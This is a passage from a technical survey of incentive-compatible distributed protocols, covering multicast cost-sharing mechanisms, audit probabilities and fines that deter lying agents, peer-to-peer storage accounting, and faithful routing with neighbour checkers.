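Losing strategyproofness matters. Feigenbaum and colleagues insisted on it partly because of an argument that nothing weaker may work on the Internet, where selfish agents acting at the same time may never settle into an equilibrium. Once relays can cheat, a designer may have to rely on an equilibrium anyway. The example suggests that reliable audits make this less risky, since B can safely be honest with a relay it distrusts if it trusts the bank.

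Viewers cannot route around a dishonest agent under the marginal cost mechanism, because it takes the tree as given, with one fixed path from the source to each viewer. B can therefore get the film only through A. Feigenbaum and colleagues also considered letting the mechanism choose the tree with the highest welfare. They proved that even finding a tree whose welfare is within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Avoiding one cheat does not require the best possible tree, but a mechanism that lets viewers change their routes would need new payment rules, and the proof suggests that simply extending the old ones will not work.

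### The alternative that covers its costs

Fines and bounties have to fit into a budget, and the marginal cost mechanism already runs a deficit without them. In *Performance Evaluation of Multicast Cost Sharing Mechanisms*, Garg and Grosu ran it on PlanetLab, a network of research computers around the world, and compared it with the main alternative, the Shapley value mechanism. The marginal cost mechanism raised less money, and they concluded that it was a poor choice for the company that supplies the film.

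The Shapley value mechanism divides the cost of each link equally among the viewers who receive the film through it. In the original example, A and B each pay 1.5 for the first link, and B also pays 1 for the second, for a total of 2.5. Together they cover the full cost of 4. The mechanism also resists viewers who coordinate their declarations. Under the marginal cost mechanism, by contrast, A could cut B's price from 2 to 1 by declaring 3 instead of 2, and would still pay nothing.

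The Shapley rule gives up some efficiency in return. If the film were worth only 1 to A, A would refuse to pay 1.5 and drop out. B would then pay the full 4, although the film passes through A anyway and letting A watch would cost nothing extra. Each time a viewer drops out, the agents must recalculate the shares. In the worst case, the viewers leave one at a time, and the number of messages grows with the number of agents times the number of viewers. An auditor would have far more to check than with two messages per link.

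Relays can cheat under this rule too. A is supposed to tell B that B's share of the first link is 1.5. If A says 2.5, B pays 3.5, which is still below its value of 4, and A keeps the extra 1. Garg and Grosu, in *Faithful Distributed Shapley Mechanisms for Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, point out more generally that both rules are strategyproof but agents can manipulate the distributed protocols that carry them out. They designed two protocols for the Shapley rule that give agents no incentive to deviate, and tested them on PlanetLab.

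### The bank's workload

A bank that checks the figures must itself be obedient, and it has to deal with every agent in the tree. Feigenbaum and colleagues distributed the calculation to spread messages evenly over the network, and they considered a design unsatisfactory if its messages bunched up on one or a few links. In a tree of 10,000 agents, the two messages per link come to 20,000 for each film. If the bank collects a copy of every message, its own connection becomes a bottleneck. A bank that holds all the values and link costs could also calculate the payments itself, which would make the distributed calculation pointless.

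Checking everything has been a burden in other systems too. Shneidman notes that SETI@home became less efficient after volunteers uploaded junk, because the project had to verify more of their calculations. Crystal, Goren and Kominers describe the same difficulty in storage networks that use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Auditing every action on the ledger would be too expensive, so these networks do much of their auditing elsewhere and must give the auditors a reason to be honest.

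Spot checks need fairly little work because of the structure of the marginal cost mechanism. To check one agent, the bank needs only the agent's declared value, the cost of its link and the figures it exchanged with its immediate neighbours. An agent with k others directly below it exchanges 2k + 2 messages, and the average across a large tree is about four. If the bank picks 100 of the 10,000 agents at random, it has to examine about 400 messages, or 2% of the 20,000. The bank can choose which agents to check after the transmission, if the agents have kept their signed messages.

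A bank's accounts may also help with security. In the 2002 routing scheme by Feigenbaum and others, networks pay for the traffic they send. Mitchell and colleagues point out that because each packet leads to a bill, it is much harder for a network to lie undetected about where a packet came from. They hoped that the accounts kept by such mechanisms would help to detect and isolate malicious agents more generally.

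Agents can also do part of the bank's work. In Ngan, Wallach and Druschel's *Enforcing Fair Sharing of Peer-to-Peer Resources*, the users of a storage network publish their own records for audit. Shneidman and Parkes have each agent's neighbours repeat its calculations. A bank that does all the checking itself will have to rely on samples. If it audits one agent in a hundred, A will usually get away with overcharging B, and a fine of slightly more than 2 will no longer deter A.

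## How often to audit and how large a fine to set

If the bank in the broadcast example audits one agent in a hundred and always recognises an overcharge, A pays a hundredth of the fine on average for overcharging. The fine must therefore be at least 200 to cancel A's gain of 2.

More generally, let g be an agent's gain from a lie, p the probability that the bank audits the report, d the detection rate and F the fine. The agent keeps the gain whether or not the bank exposes the lie. It therefore gains g for certain and expects to lose pdF, so lying does not pay if

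F ≥ g/(pd)

With g = 10, p = 0.05 and d = 0.9, the bank exposes 4.5% of lies, and the fine must be at least 10/0.045, or about 222. If the bank can also take back the gain from each lie it exposes, the minimum fine falls by 10, to about 212.

The formula assumes that agents care only about their average gains and losses. A smaller fine is enough to deter a cautious agent, while one that likes to gamble needs a larger fine. The designer also has to know the most an agent can gain by lying. It is safer to go slightly above the minimum, because at the minimum an agent does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

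### What honest agents lose

Auditors sometimes make mistakes. Let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the probability that an audit of a truthful report wrongly finds it false. An honest agent then expects to lose pfF, while a liar expects to gain g − pdF. Honesty is at least as good as lying if

F ≥ g/(p(d − f))

A false-alarm rate of 0.02 raises the smallest fine in the example from 222 to 227. As f approaches d, the smallest fine grows without limit, because fining honest and false reports equally often does not deter false reporting.

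At the smallest sufficient fine, an honest agent expects to lose

pfF = fg/(d − f)

on each report, or about 0.23 in the example. The audit probability has dropped out of this formula. If the bank audits less often, fewer honest agents pay a fine, but each of them pays more:

| Audit probability | Smallest fine | Chance of a fine for an honest report | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
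| 1 | 11.4 | 2% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 22.7 | 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 227 | 0.1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 1,136 | 0.02% | 0.23 |

Better audits reduce an honest agent's expected loss. Suppose the bank repeats every audit that finds a report false, and collects the fine only if the second audit gives the same result. If the errors are independent, the detection rate falls to 0.81 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0004. The smallest fine at p = 0.05 rises to 247, but the honest agent's expected loss falls from 0.23 to about 0.005.

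### When a stake caps the fine

An agent may be unable to pay a fine of 222, or may disappear before the bank can collect it. A common remedy is to demand a stake in advance, but then the fine cannot exceed the stake. If the stake is 50, the bank has to audit more often instead:

p ≥ 10/(0.9 × 50) ≈ 0.22

The bank must now audit about 222 of every 1,000 reports, rather than 50. If the stake is below 11.1, lying is profitable even when the bank audits every report, because audits miss one lie in ten.

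A stake large enough to deter one false report may not deter an agent that can send many before any audit settles. Suppose an agent has staked 222 and the bank again audits each report with probability 0.05, so that it exposes each lie with probability 0.045. The agent sends 100 false reports before the first audit settles and gains 1,000. The bank will expose at least one of the lies with probability 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99, but it can take the stake only once. The agent's expected loss is therefore about 220, which leaves it 780 ahead. If the bank could collect 222 for every lie it exposed, the agent's expected loss would be about 1,000, which would cancel its gain.

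To deter an agent with n unsettled reports, a single stake has to be at least

ng/(1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ)

For 100 reports this comes to about 1,010. The bank can demand that much, limit the number of unsettled reports or withhold payment until the audits are over.

However, making an agent forfeit a large stake for a single false report is hard on honest agents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02, an honest agent that submits 100 reports has a 9.5% chance of losing the whole stake. Allowing for false alarms, the stake has to be about 1,120, so the agent loses about 106 on average. With a separate fine of 227 for each report found false, it would lose only 23 on average.

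### Economic origins and rewards for the truthful

Economists studied this trade-off long before peer-to-peer networks existed. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Research on tax audits still cites it, including Ravikumar and Zhang's *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (2011). In 1979 Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one party must pay to verify what the other reports. The best contract in that setting requires verification only after certain reports, such as an insurance claim or a firm's default on its debt. He also found that random checks can work better than a fixed rule.

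In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that, in very general circumstances, a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds truthful. The reward helps because a liar who is exposed misses out on it. If the bank pays r to every agent whose report passes an audit, and there are no false alarms, the deterrence condition becomes

F + r ≥ g/(pd)

With a stake of 50 and an audit probability of 0.05, a reward of 172 would be enough to deter false reports. But the bank would then pay honest agents an average of 8.6 per report. It could instead audit 22% of reports and pay no rewards, which means about 17 more audits per 100 reports. In this example, rewards are cheaper only if an audit costs more than 50.

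### Which reports to audit

So far, the bank has audited every report with the same probability. If it knows something about the agents, it can run fewer audits by skipping reports that must be true.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The score combines facts from the agency's own records with facts that applicants report about themselves. The benefit is worth 1 to each applicant, and the agency can afford B audits. An audit always reveals the truth, and a liar who fails one loses the benefit and pays a fine c. If φ is the probability of an audit, an applicant who does not qualify gains

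1 − (1 + c)φ

from a successful false claim. Lying therefore stops paying once c reaches 1/φ − 1. This is the earlier condition for a bank that takes back the gain, with g = 1 and perfect detection.

A report is a sure truth if the agency's records imply that the applicant qualifies, and a sure lie if it describes a combination of facts that never occurs. All other reports that win the benefit are suspicious. Suppose everyone who receives a certain pension has a condition that qualifies them for the benefit. If two applicants report the condition but only one receives the pension, an agency that can audit only one of them should audit the applicant without the pension.

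Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to audit every sure lie and no sure truths, and to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. Every successful lie brings the same benefit, and applicants lose nothing by telling one unless they are caught. If the agency audited one kind of suspicious report less often, liars would switch to it. With 10 audits for 50 suspicious reports, the audit probability φ is 0.2, and a fine of 4 is enough to remove the gain from lying.

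The policy can be hard to carry out. Checking whether a report is a sure truth may require searching a huge number of possible combinations of facts, and is NP-hard in general. Calculating how much an applicant can still gain by lying is harder still, even with two applicants and a uniform distribution of facts, because the chance of an audit depends on how many suspicious reports the others are likely to send. For some common scoring rules, including linear ones, the agency can calculate the gain quickly if the distribution of facts is simple enough. Otherwise, it can often estimate the gain by simulation.

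If only the k applicants with the highest scores receive a benefit, the value of a lie depends on everyone else's scores, and finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. But the agency can still audit each of the k winners with probability B/k, and nobody then gains by lying if (1 + c)B/k is at least 1. With k = 20 winners and B = 5 audits, a fine of c = 3 is enough.

### Claims of different sizes

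When some claims pay more than others, liars prefer the larger ones, and equal audit rates waste effort on the small ones. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model a very large population of agents with m types, ordered by the payment each is due. An agent that reports type k receives pay(k). The bank audits such reports with probability pₖ, and an agent that falsely reported type k then pays a penalty pen(k), which is at least as large as the payment. A liar who reports type k therefore expects

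pay(k) − pₖ pen(k)

This amount does not depend on the liar's true type, so all liars favour the same claim. Agents whose honest payment is below the value of that claim lie, and those whose honest payment is above it tell the truth. To hold the value of claiming type k down to some level u, the bank needs an audit rate of

pₖ = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k)

This is the deterrence condition again, solved for p and with perfect detection.

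In an example from Das and colleagues, half the agents are due 1 and half are due 2. The penalty for a false claim to the higher payment is 4, and each audit costs the bank 1. An agent due 1 gains 1 by lying, so the critical audit rate is 1/4. Just above that rate, everyone tells the truth and the bank's payoff is close to 1.875 per agent. At exactly 1/4, agents due 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Shneidman and Parkes assume that indifferent agents comply, but Das and colleagues assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the bank. All the agents due 1 then lie, and the payoff drops to 0.25. The bank can get as close as it likes to 1.875 but can never reach it, so no policy is exactly optimal.

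The bank can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps proportional to m². It only has to consider which type is the lowest to report truthfully and which type the liars below it will claim. For each pair, it tests two sets of audit rates, one near each end of the range that produces this behaviour. No method can be faster by more than a constant factor, because reading the table of what each report is worth to the bank already takes that long.

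The best policy may let some agents lie. In the same example, if only 5% of agents are low types, auditing just over a quarter of the high claims keeps everyone honest and gives the bank about 1.76 per agent. If the bank audits nobody, all the low types lie, but it gets 1.80 per agent because it saves the cost of the audits. In simulations by Das and colleagues, a bank that maximised its own payoff audited more than a bank that maximised the combined welfare of bank and agents. The second bank tolerated more false claims in return for lower audit costs.

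If the bank doubles every penalty, it can halve every audit rate without changing any agent's expected payoff from lying, which halves the cost of auditing. A bank that does not know how common each type is can learn from experience. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows no faster than n√(Tm² log m), where n is the size of the population, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

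### Fixed and adaptive audits

The bank could also set the audit rates after seeing all the reports. If unusually many agents claim the highest payment, for instance, it could audit those claims more often. Das and colleagues call such a policy adaptive and prove that it gives the bank no advantage over rates announced in advance, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. A single agent is too small to change the overall pattern of reports, so in any equilibrium it faces a fixed set of audit rates, which the bank could have announced from the start.

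The proof applies to a bank that pays for each audit and can carry out as many as it wants. With a fixed budget, honesty and universal lying can both be equilibria, because the bank can audit a smaller share of claims when more agents lie. Suppose the example has 1,000 agents, with equal numbers of each type, and the bank can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 agents claim the higher payment and the bank can audit 40% of them, well above the critical rate of 25%. But if all 1,000 claim it, the bank can audit only 20%, and lying is profitable.

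The budget that rules out universal lying is

B > n × (pay(m − 1) − pay(m − 2))/pen(m − 1)

where m − 1 is the highest type, since the numbering starts at 0. In the example this means more than 250 audits. With a smaller budget, everyone claiming the highest payment is an equilibrium under any policy the bank can afford. With a larger one, Das and colleagues can compute the best adaptive policy in a number of steps proportional to m².

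Estornell and colleagues ask only whether one applicant gains by lying when all the others are honest. By that less demanding standard, 200 audits would be enough. A designer who cannot count on the others to be honest should plan for the larger number.

Both models assume that audits never err and that the auditor carries out the audits it has announced. Das and colleagues leave noisy audits as an open problem.

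### Audits without money

Some organisations, such as a food bank or a non-profit that shares out computing time, cannot fine agents and may only be able to refuse them resources in future. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study how effective this threat can be. In each of T rounds, K agents report how much they value a resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a planner gives it to one of them. The planner can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, but cannot take the resource back.

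In their simplest scheme, the planner gives the resource to the agent with the highest report, audits the winner with a fixed probability p and permanently excludes any agent whose report was false. Let V be the value an agent expects from all future rounds. A lie gains at most 1, so the agent has no reason to lie if

pV ≥ 1

The threat of losing future allocations replaces the fine. With K agents and an audit probability of p, the total welfare lost, compared with always choosing the agent who values the resource most, is at most K(K − 1)/p. For 5 agents and an audit probability of 0.05, this bound is 400, however long the game lasts. The planner conducts 500 audits over 10,000 rounds.

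A fixed audit rate works poorly with this threat because V shrinks as the final round approaches. If an agent expects to gain 0.1 per round, its future is worth 100 with 1,000 rounds left, so an audit probability of 1% deters it from lying. With 100 rounds left, the planner needs a probability of 10%. With fewer than 10 rounds left, the agent's future is worth less than 1, and even a certain audit may not stop it from lying. But the planner would exclude it after one successful lie, which limits the damage.

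The planner could therefore set each agent's audit rate in inverse proportion to the value of its remaining future, if it knew that value. Dai and colleagues assume that it does not. Their main mechanism, AdaAudit, estimates how often each agent wins rather than relying on the values agents report. Agents can object to these estimates. Rivals have a reason to object when an agent's estimate is too high, because the planner will audit that agent too rarely, and the agent itself has a reason to object when its estimate is too low, because it will face too many audits.

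AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total welfare loss is at most K², however many rounds there are. The expected number of audits grows only with K³ log T/c, where at least one agent always values the resource at c or more. Unlike the simple scheme's guarantee, which covers every equilibrium, this one covers only one. Dai and colleagues also prove that if the expected number of audits falls below a certain constant, the welfare loss can grow almost as fast as the square root of T.

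The savings appear only in long games. Suppose 5 agents each win a fifth of the time and c is 0.5. Once the estimates are in place, AdaAudit sets the audit probability at 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left, so it audits every winner in the last 1,040 rounds. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 8,200 audits, or less than 1% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it adds up to about 3,400, far more than the simple scheme's 500.

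The mechanism also works when agents can distort the audit. If every agent can shift the result by up to the same fixed amount, each has a reason to exaggerate its value by that amount. The ranking of the agents stays the same, so the resource still goes to the right agent and the same bounds hold.

### Obedient, rational and malicious workers

Losing future allocations, like a fine, deters only agents that care about the loss. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet-based Master-Worker Computing with Untrusted and Selfish Workers* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2010) combines obedient, rational and malicious agents in one model. A master sends the same task to an odd number of workers. With some probability it audits them by doing the task itself, and otherwise it accepts the majority's answer. Malicious workers always send a wrong answer, and all wrong answers are identical, which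 is the worst case for a majority vote.

A rational worker cheats to save the cost of computing. Suppose this cost is 10, the payment is 20 and the fine is 80. If the master pays everyone when it does not audit, a cheat saves 10 for certain, but loses the payment and the fine if an audit takes place. Honesty is better if the audit probability exceeds

cost/(fine + payment) = 10/(80 + 20) = 10%

Paying only workers who agree with the majority can discourage honesty, because if all the others cheat, an honest worker is in the minority and earns nothing for its effort. To make honesty the better choice even then, the master has to audit with a probability of at least (20 + 10)/(80 + 2 × 20), or 25%.

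Malicious workers ignore these incentives, so the other workers must outvote them or the master must catch them in an audit. Suppose each of three workers is malicious with probability 0.1, and the master accepts at most a 1% risk of a wrong result. The probability that malicious workers form a majority is 2.8%. Even if every rational worker is honest, the master must audit about 64% of the time to reduce the risk to 1%. Fernández Anta and colleagues propose a more cautious rule for such cases, which assumes that the rational workers cheat too. If each worker is rational with probability 0.6, the rule requires audits almost 99% of the time.

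The master can instead hire more workers. With nine workers, the probability of a malicious majority falls to about 0.09%. The master then only has to keep the rational workers honest, and auditing with a probability just above 10% is enough if the master pays every worker when it does not audit. But it has to pay for nine answers instead of three, so the better choice depends on whether audits or workers cost more.

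Fernández Anta and colleagues also apply the model to volunteer projects such as SETI@home. They assume that volunteers bear no cost for computing and value the recognition they receive. Cheating then saves nothing, so an audit probability at or close to zero keeps rational volunteers honest. But the SETI@home volunteers who uploaded junk did gain, because faking results moved them up the leader board faster. The model leaves out this gain, so the audit rate it gives would not have deterred them.

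## Checking an agent's report against its neighbours' records

A master that redoes tasks to check the results, or a bank that collects every message, soon has too much work in a large network. The agents can take over much of the checking because they already know something about the agents they deal with. A user who stores a file on another machine knows the file's size, and a router knows what it sent to its neighbour. Ngan and colleagues base their audits on this knowledge, as do Shneidman and Parkes.

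### Accounts that have to match

In the storage network of Ngan and colleagues, users keep copies of their files on each other's disks. Each user may take up as much space on other machines as it offers on its own. A user values space on another machine more than the same amount on its own, so both sides gain from the exchange without needing to pay each other.

A central broker could keep the accounts, but nobody could store anything while the broker was offline. Ngan and colleagues also considered giving each agent a group of managers who approve its requests. This slows every request and works only if fewer than a third of the managers are dishonest. Managers who wrongly approve a request suffer no penalty, so an agent could bribe them.

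Their preferred design has no managers. Every agent publishes a signed usage file with three parts:

- its advertised capacity, meaning the space it offers to others
- a local list of the files it holds for others, with their owners and sizes
- a remote list of its own files that others hold, with their sizes

An agent may store more files as long as its advertised capacity exceeds the total of its remote list, counting every copy. B checks this in A's usage file before accepting a file from A. A then adds the file to its remote list, and B adds it to its local list.

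The entry in the remote list uses up part of A's allowance, so A would like to leave it out. B therefore rereads A's usage file from time to time, a check that Ngan and colleagues call a normal audit. If the entry is missing, the space no longer counts against A's allowance, and B can delete the file.

If A knew that B was asking, it could show B a version with the entry and everyone else a version without it. Auditors therefore send their requests at random times through a relay that hides who they are. Since all of A's partners audit it this way, A cannot tell which entries a particular auditor expects to see.

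Matching lists do not prove that B still has the file, so another agent with a copy challenges B to return the hash of a few randomly chosen blocks. B needs the file to answer, and could try to fetch the file from a third agent. But the challenger has told every agent with a copy about the test, and they would report the request.

### A chain of false entries

A can also cheat by advertising space it does not have. Suppose it has a 20-gigabyte disk but advertises 100 gigabytes, so that it can store 100 gigabytes of its own files elsewhere. Other agents may then ask to use the missing 80. To turn them away, A claims that it is already holding 80 gigabytes for C.

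An auditor who compares A's local list with C's remote list will notice the false entry, unless C has agreed to list the 80 gigabytes too. But listing them uses up C's allowance, so C needs a false entry of its own. D, which helps C, then needs one as well. The table shows the result in gigabytes, with one copy of each file.

| Agent | Actual disk | Advertised | Remote list | Local list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
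| A | 20 | 100 | 100 real | 20 real, 80 supposedly for C |
| C | 20 | 100 | 20 real, 80 supposedly on A's disk | 20 real, 80 supposedly for D |
| D | 20 | 100 | 20 real, 80 supposedly on C's disk | 20 real, 80 supposedly for H |

H is honest and has no such files in its remote list. A's and C's local lists pass a comparison, so the whole fraud depends on D, the "cheating anchor", whose accounts do not balance.

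The three could try to close the chain by having D name A instead of H. A would then have to add 80 gigabytes to its remote list, which would leave it only 20 for its own files, and its gain would be gone. The same is true of any group. Let L be the space the group provides to outsiders, R the space outsiders provide to the group, and I the total of the invented entries between its members. If all the accounts balance, each invented entry appears once in a local list and once in a remote list. If the members also claim that their disks are full, their advertised capacity is L + I, and their remote lists, which add up to R + I, cannot exceed it:

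R + I ≤ L + I, and therefore R ≤ L

The group can invent as many internal entries as it likes, but it gets no more space from outsiders than it provides.

The members could avoid false entries by advertising empty space and hoping that nobody asks for it. Ngan and colleagues assume that the network is nearly full, so somebody would soon ask for it.

The same lists can also record honest sales. An agent with spare space can sell a gigabyte by adding it to its remote list, while the buyer adds a matching entry to its local list. The buyer can then advertise a gigabyte more than it has, because the seller has given up the same amount.

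### How soon a random audit finds the gap

An auditor could follow the chain from A to C to D, but with hundreds of files on every list, this would take far too many messages. Instead, each agent occasionally picks another at random and compares that agent's local list with the remote lists of all the owners named in it. In the example, the auditor finds the mismatch only if it picks D.

Suppose that there are n agents, c of them conspirators, and that each honest agent carries out one random audit per period. The chance that none of them picks D in a given period is

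((n − 2)/(n − 1))^(n − c) ≈ e^(−(1 − c/n))

The approximation holds for large networks. Ngan and colleagues put the chance of finding the anchor within three periods at more than 95%. But they also state that a period's audits miss it with a probability above 1/e, or 37%, which makes 95% roughly the most that three periods can achieve. The chance is lower if the conspirators are numerous, because they do not report each other:

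| Conspirators' share of agents | Found within one period | Found within three periods | Periods needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 63% | 95% | 3 |
| 30% | 50% | 88% | 5 |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 6 |

The size of the network hardly affects D's chance of going undetected, because a larger network also has more auditors. With one audit a day, D has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for ten days, even if half the agents are conspirators.

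Once the others have expelled D, C's entry for D has no counterpart, so C becomes the new anchor, followed by A. If the conspirators are few and do not rewrite their lists, random audits take about 1.6 periods on average to find each one, so A, the third to be found, would last nearly five periods.

Ngan and colleagues call the anchor's usage file "a signed confession". It is weaker evidence than two contradictory statements signed by the same agent, because the mismatch is between D's file and H's. H may have stored 80 gigabytes with D and then dropped the entry to recover its allowance, and the two usage files would look the same. A storage request signed by H would show whether D's entry is true, since D could produce one if H had stored the data but could not forge one otherwise.

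### What the storage audits cost

Ngan and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 agents, each holding an average of 285 files. Partners audited each entry in a remote list about four times a day, and every agent carried out one random audit a day. The accounting used less than 80 bits per second of each agent's upload bandwidth, or less than a megabyte a day, not counting the traffic for storing and fetching files.

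The overhead per agent was almost the same in networks of 1,000 and 100,000 agents, but it grew in proportion to the number of files. Agents could save bandwidth by fetching only the changes since their last audit. They still had to request the complete file now and then, because asking for changes since a particular version may reveal who the auditor is. With this saving, audits had about the same overhead as groups of managers, whose overhead rose steeply when agents joined and left often.

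Every agent in the simulation followed the rules, so the results show that the audits add little overhead, but not whether they would deter cheating.

### Neighbours who repeat the calculation

Two trading partners can compare their accounts of a transaction because both saw it, but a neighbour can check a routing table only by repeating the long calculation that produced it.

In the 2002 routing scheme, each network receives its declared cost plus the amount it saves the system. Suppose X can send packets to Z either through D and C, which each cost 1 per packet, or through A, which costs 5. The cheaper route costs 2. Without C, a packet would cost 5, so C receives its own cost of 1 plus the saving of 3. D also receives 4, so X owes 8 per packet in total. But X calculates this sum itself. If it enters 1 for each network instead of 4, it saves 6 on every packet.

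The designers of the 2002 scheme saw this problem and suggested that the networks could sign all their messages. Shneidman and Parkes wanted to use as few signatures as possible, so they made every agent a checker for each of its neighbours. They assume that at least two separate paths always connect any two agents, so every agent has at least two checkers.

Checkers need the same inputs as the agent they check, so each agent must copy every message it receives to all its neighbours. Suppose P has neighbours Q, R and S, and Q sends P a message m. If P passes an altered message m′ to R and S, they will work from m′, while Q will work from m because it wrote the original. Whatever result P then reports, at least one checker will have a different one. The bank discovers this by comparing hashes of the results, without doing the calculation itself.

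P might instead invent a price update and claim that it came from Q. To prevent this, each entry in the price table carries a tag naming the neighbour that caused its latest change. Q sent no such update, so its copy of the table will differ from P's.

Dividing the work carefully can reduce the need for checks. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, point out that a bidder in a second-price auction would like to understate the highest rival bid. A designer can therefore give that part of the calculation to someone else. Similarly, the 2002 routing scheme's rules for updating prices prevent a network from raising its own income by altering the price messages it sends. A network can still gain by understating what it owes.

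Parkes and Shneidman also show that a centre can make honest calculation attractive without checkers if it is willing to lose money. It pays each agent the total value that the others get from the outcome. In the earlier car auction, A's car is worth 10,000 to A, so when A wins, the centre gives A the car for free and pays B 10,000. If B falsely announced itself the winner, it would get only the car, which is worth 8,000 to B.

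### Four phases and their penalties

The routing protocol has four phases. Shneidman sets them out in detail in his thesis:

1. **Costs.** Each agent declares its cost, and the others pass the figure on until everyone has the same list. Agents raise a flag if they hear two different costs for the same network. A single agent cannot suppress or change another's figure everywhere, because the figure also travels by a path that avoids it.
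2. **Routes.** Each agent works out its cheapest routes, and its checkers do the same. Checkers reject any route whose cost does not agree with the list from the first phase.
3. **Prices.** Each agent works out what it owes the networks on its routes, and its checkers repeat the calculation.
4. **Traffic.** The agents send packets and record what they owe. Their checkers keep tallies of their own and count the packets that enter and leave each neighbour.

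At the end of each of the first three phases, the bank compares hashes of the results. If they differ, it makes the agents start again, so nobody can send traffic until the results agree. Shneidman and Parkes assume that every agent strongly dislikes this delay. The bank does not have to work out who lied, but the delay also penalises honest agents. A malicious agent could hold up the whole network by sending a wrong hash every time.

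In the fourth phase the bank collects fines. Suppose X sends 1,000 packets to Z and reports that it owes 2,000 instead of 8,000. D carried the packets and reports the correct sum. The bank sets the fine slightly above the difference of 6,000, which leaves X a little worse off than if it had told the truth. The bank fines the agents whose figures disagree, so a checker that invents a discrepancy also pays, but the honest neighbour it contradicts may pay too.

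The packet counts expose other forms of cheating. If more packets enter an agent than leave it, not counting those addressed to it, the agent has dropped some. If X labels its own packets as somebody else's to avoid paying for them, more packets will leave it than its checkers saw enter. The fine is the highest payment due to any one network, multiplied by the length of the longest route. If those figures are 4 and 2, the fine is 8, which is the amount X avoids paying on a single packet. The bank would therefore have to charge the fine for each packet.

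### Why no agent gains by deviating

Shneidman and Parkes call a protocol faithful if following all of it, from declarations to messages and calculations, is an ex post Nash equilibrium. They prove that three conditions are enough:

- The rule would be strategyproof if a trusted centre carried it out.
- An agent does at least as well by passing messages on correctly as by altering them, whatever it declares and however it calculates. This is strong communication compatibility.
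- An agent does at least as well by calculating correctly as by miscalculating, whatever it declares and whatever it does with messages. This is strong algorithm compatibility.

The second and third conditions assume that all the other agents follow the protocol. The words "whatever it" matter because an agent can use one lie to hide another. The bank might catch P if P altered only a message or only a calculation, but miss a combination of the two.

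To see why the conditions are enough, suppose that agent i cheats in every possible way while the others follow the protocol. If it starts passing messages on correctly and changes nothing else, the second condition says that it is no worse off. If it then corrects its calculations as well, the third condition says that it is again no worse off. It may still be declaring a false cost θ′ᵢ, but this now has the same effect as declaring it to a trusted centre:

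g(s*ᵢ(θ′ᵢ), s*₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)) = f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

Here g is the outcome of the agents' conduct, s* is the conduct the protocol prescribes, and f is the centre's rule. Because f is strategyproof, agent i also does at least as well by declaring its true cost as by declaring any other. This step holds only if the agent declares the same cost to everyone, which the flags in the first phase enforce.

The division into phases makes the conditions much easier to prove. If an agent could deviate in ten ways in each of four phases, a designer would have to rule out 14,640 combinations of deviations. Because the bank confirms the result of each phase before the next one starts, Shneidman and Parkes can examine the phases separately, which leaves 40 cases.

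They also have to show that the checkers will not let a lie pass. Often a checker would lose money by doing so. For example, if P calculates a false route that leaves out a neighbour, that neighbour, who is one of P's checkers, would lose the income from P's packets.

A lie that benefits the checker is harder to rule out. X could record that it owes D more than it should and C less. But the prices are symmetrical, so X owes C as much for a packet to Z as Z owes C for a packet to X. Z's table therefore won't match X's unless the two have agreed on the same false price, and the proof assumes that agents do not collude.

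### Why the guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness

The original rule is strategyproof, but the protocol achieves only an ex post Nash equilibrium because, as in the broadcast example, an agent's best declaration depends on what the others do with it. Suppose C's true cost is 6 instead of 1. If everyone follows the protocol, packets from X to Z go through A at a cost of 5, and C carries none of them.

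Suppose the other agents halve C's figure as they pass it on. The route through D and C then seems to cost 4, so C has to carry the packets. It receives its supposed cost of 3 plus a supposed saving of 1, and loses 2 on every packet. C would have done better to declare 12.

There may also be equilibria in which the agents depart from the protocol together. Shneidman and Parkes require only one equilibrium in which everyone follows it. They expect some agents to simply run the software they receive, and they expect this to keep the rest from settling on another equilibrium.

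### The cost of many neighbours

Shneidman simulated the first three phases on a map of about 8,900 networks, drawn from Internet routing data of May 2002. The table shows how many megabytes of messages each network received, with the networks ranked by the amount:

| Position in the ranking | Original scheme | With checkers | With checkers and at most 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
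| Median | 2.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 95th percentile | 2.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Highest | 48.6 | 4,949.5 | 189.3 |

He estimates that the increase is between 2 and 100 times. The best-connected network had 2,615 neighbours and had to check nearly a third of all other networks, but 94% of networks had ten neighbours or fewer.

When Shneidman removed links so that no network had more than 100 neighbours, the increase fell to between 2 and 10 times. Some packets then had to take longer routes, which passed through 1.4 more networks on average.

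A designer cannot simply appoint fewer checkers, because the sender of each message has to be one of them. Otherwise P could give all its checkers the same altered copy, and nobody would notice. PeerReview needs far fewer checkers because an agent cannot alter a message without invalidating the sender's signature. Shneidman regards the extra traffic as the trade-off for avoiding signatures between neighbours.

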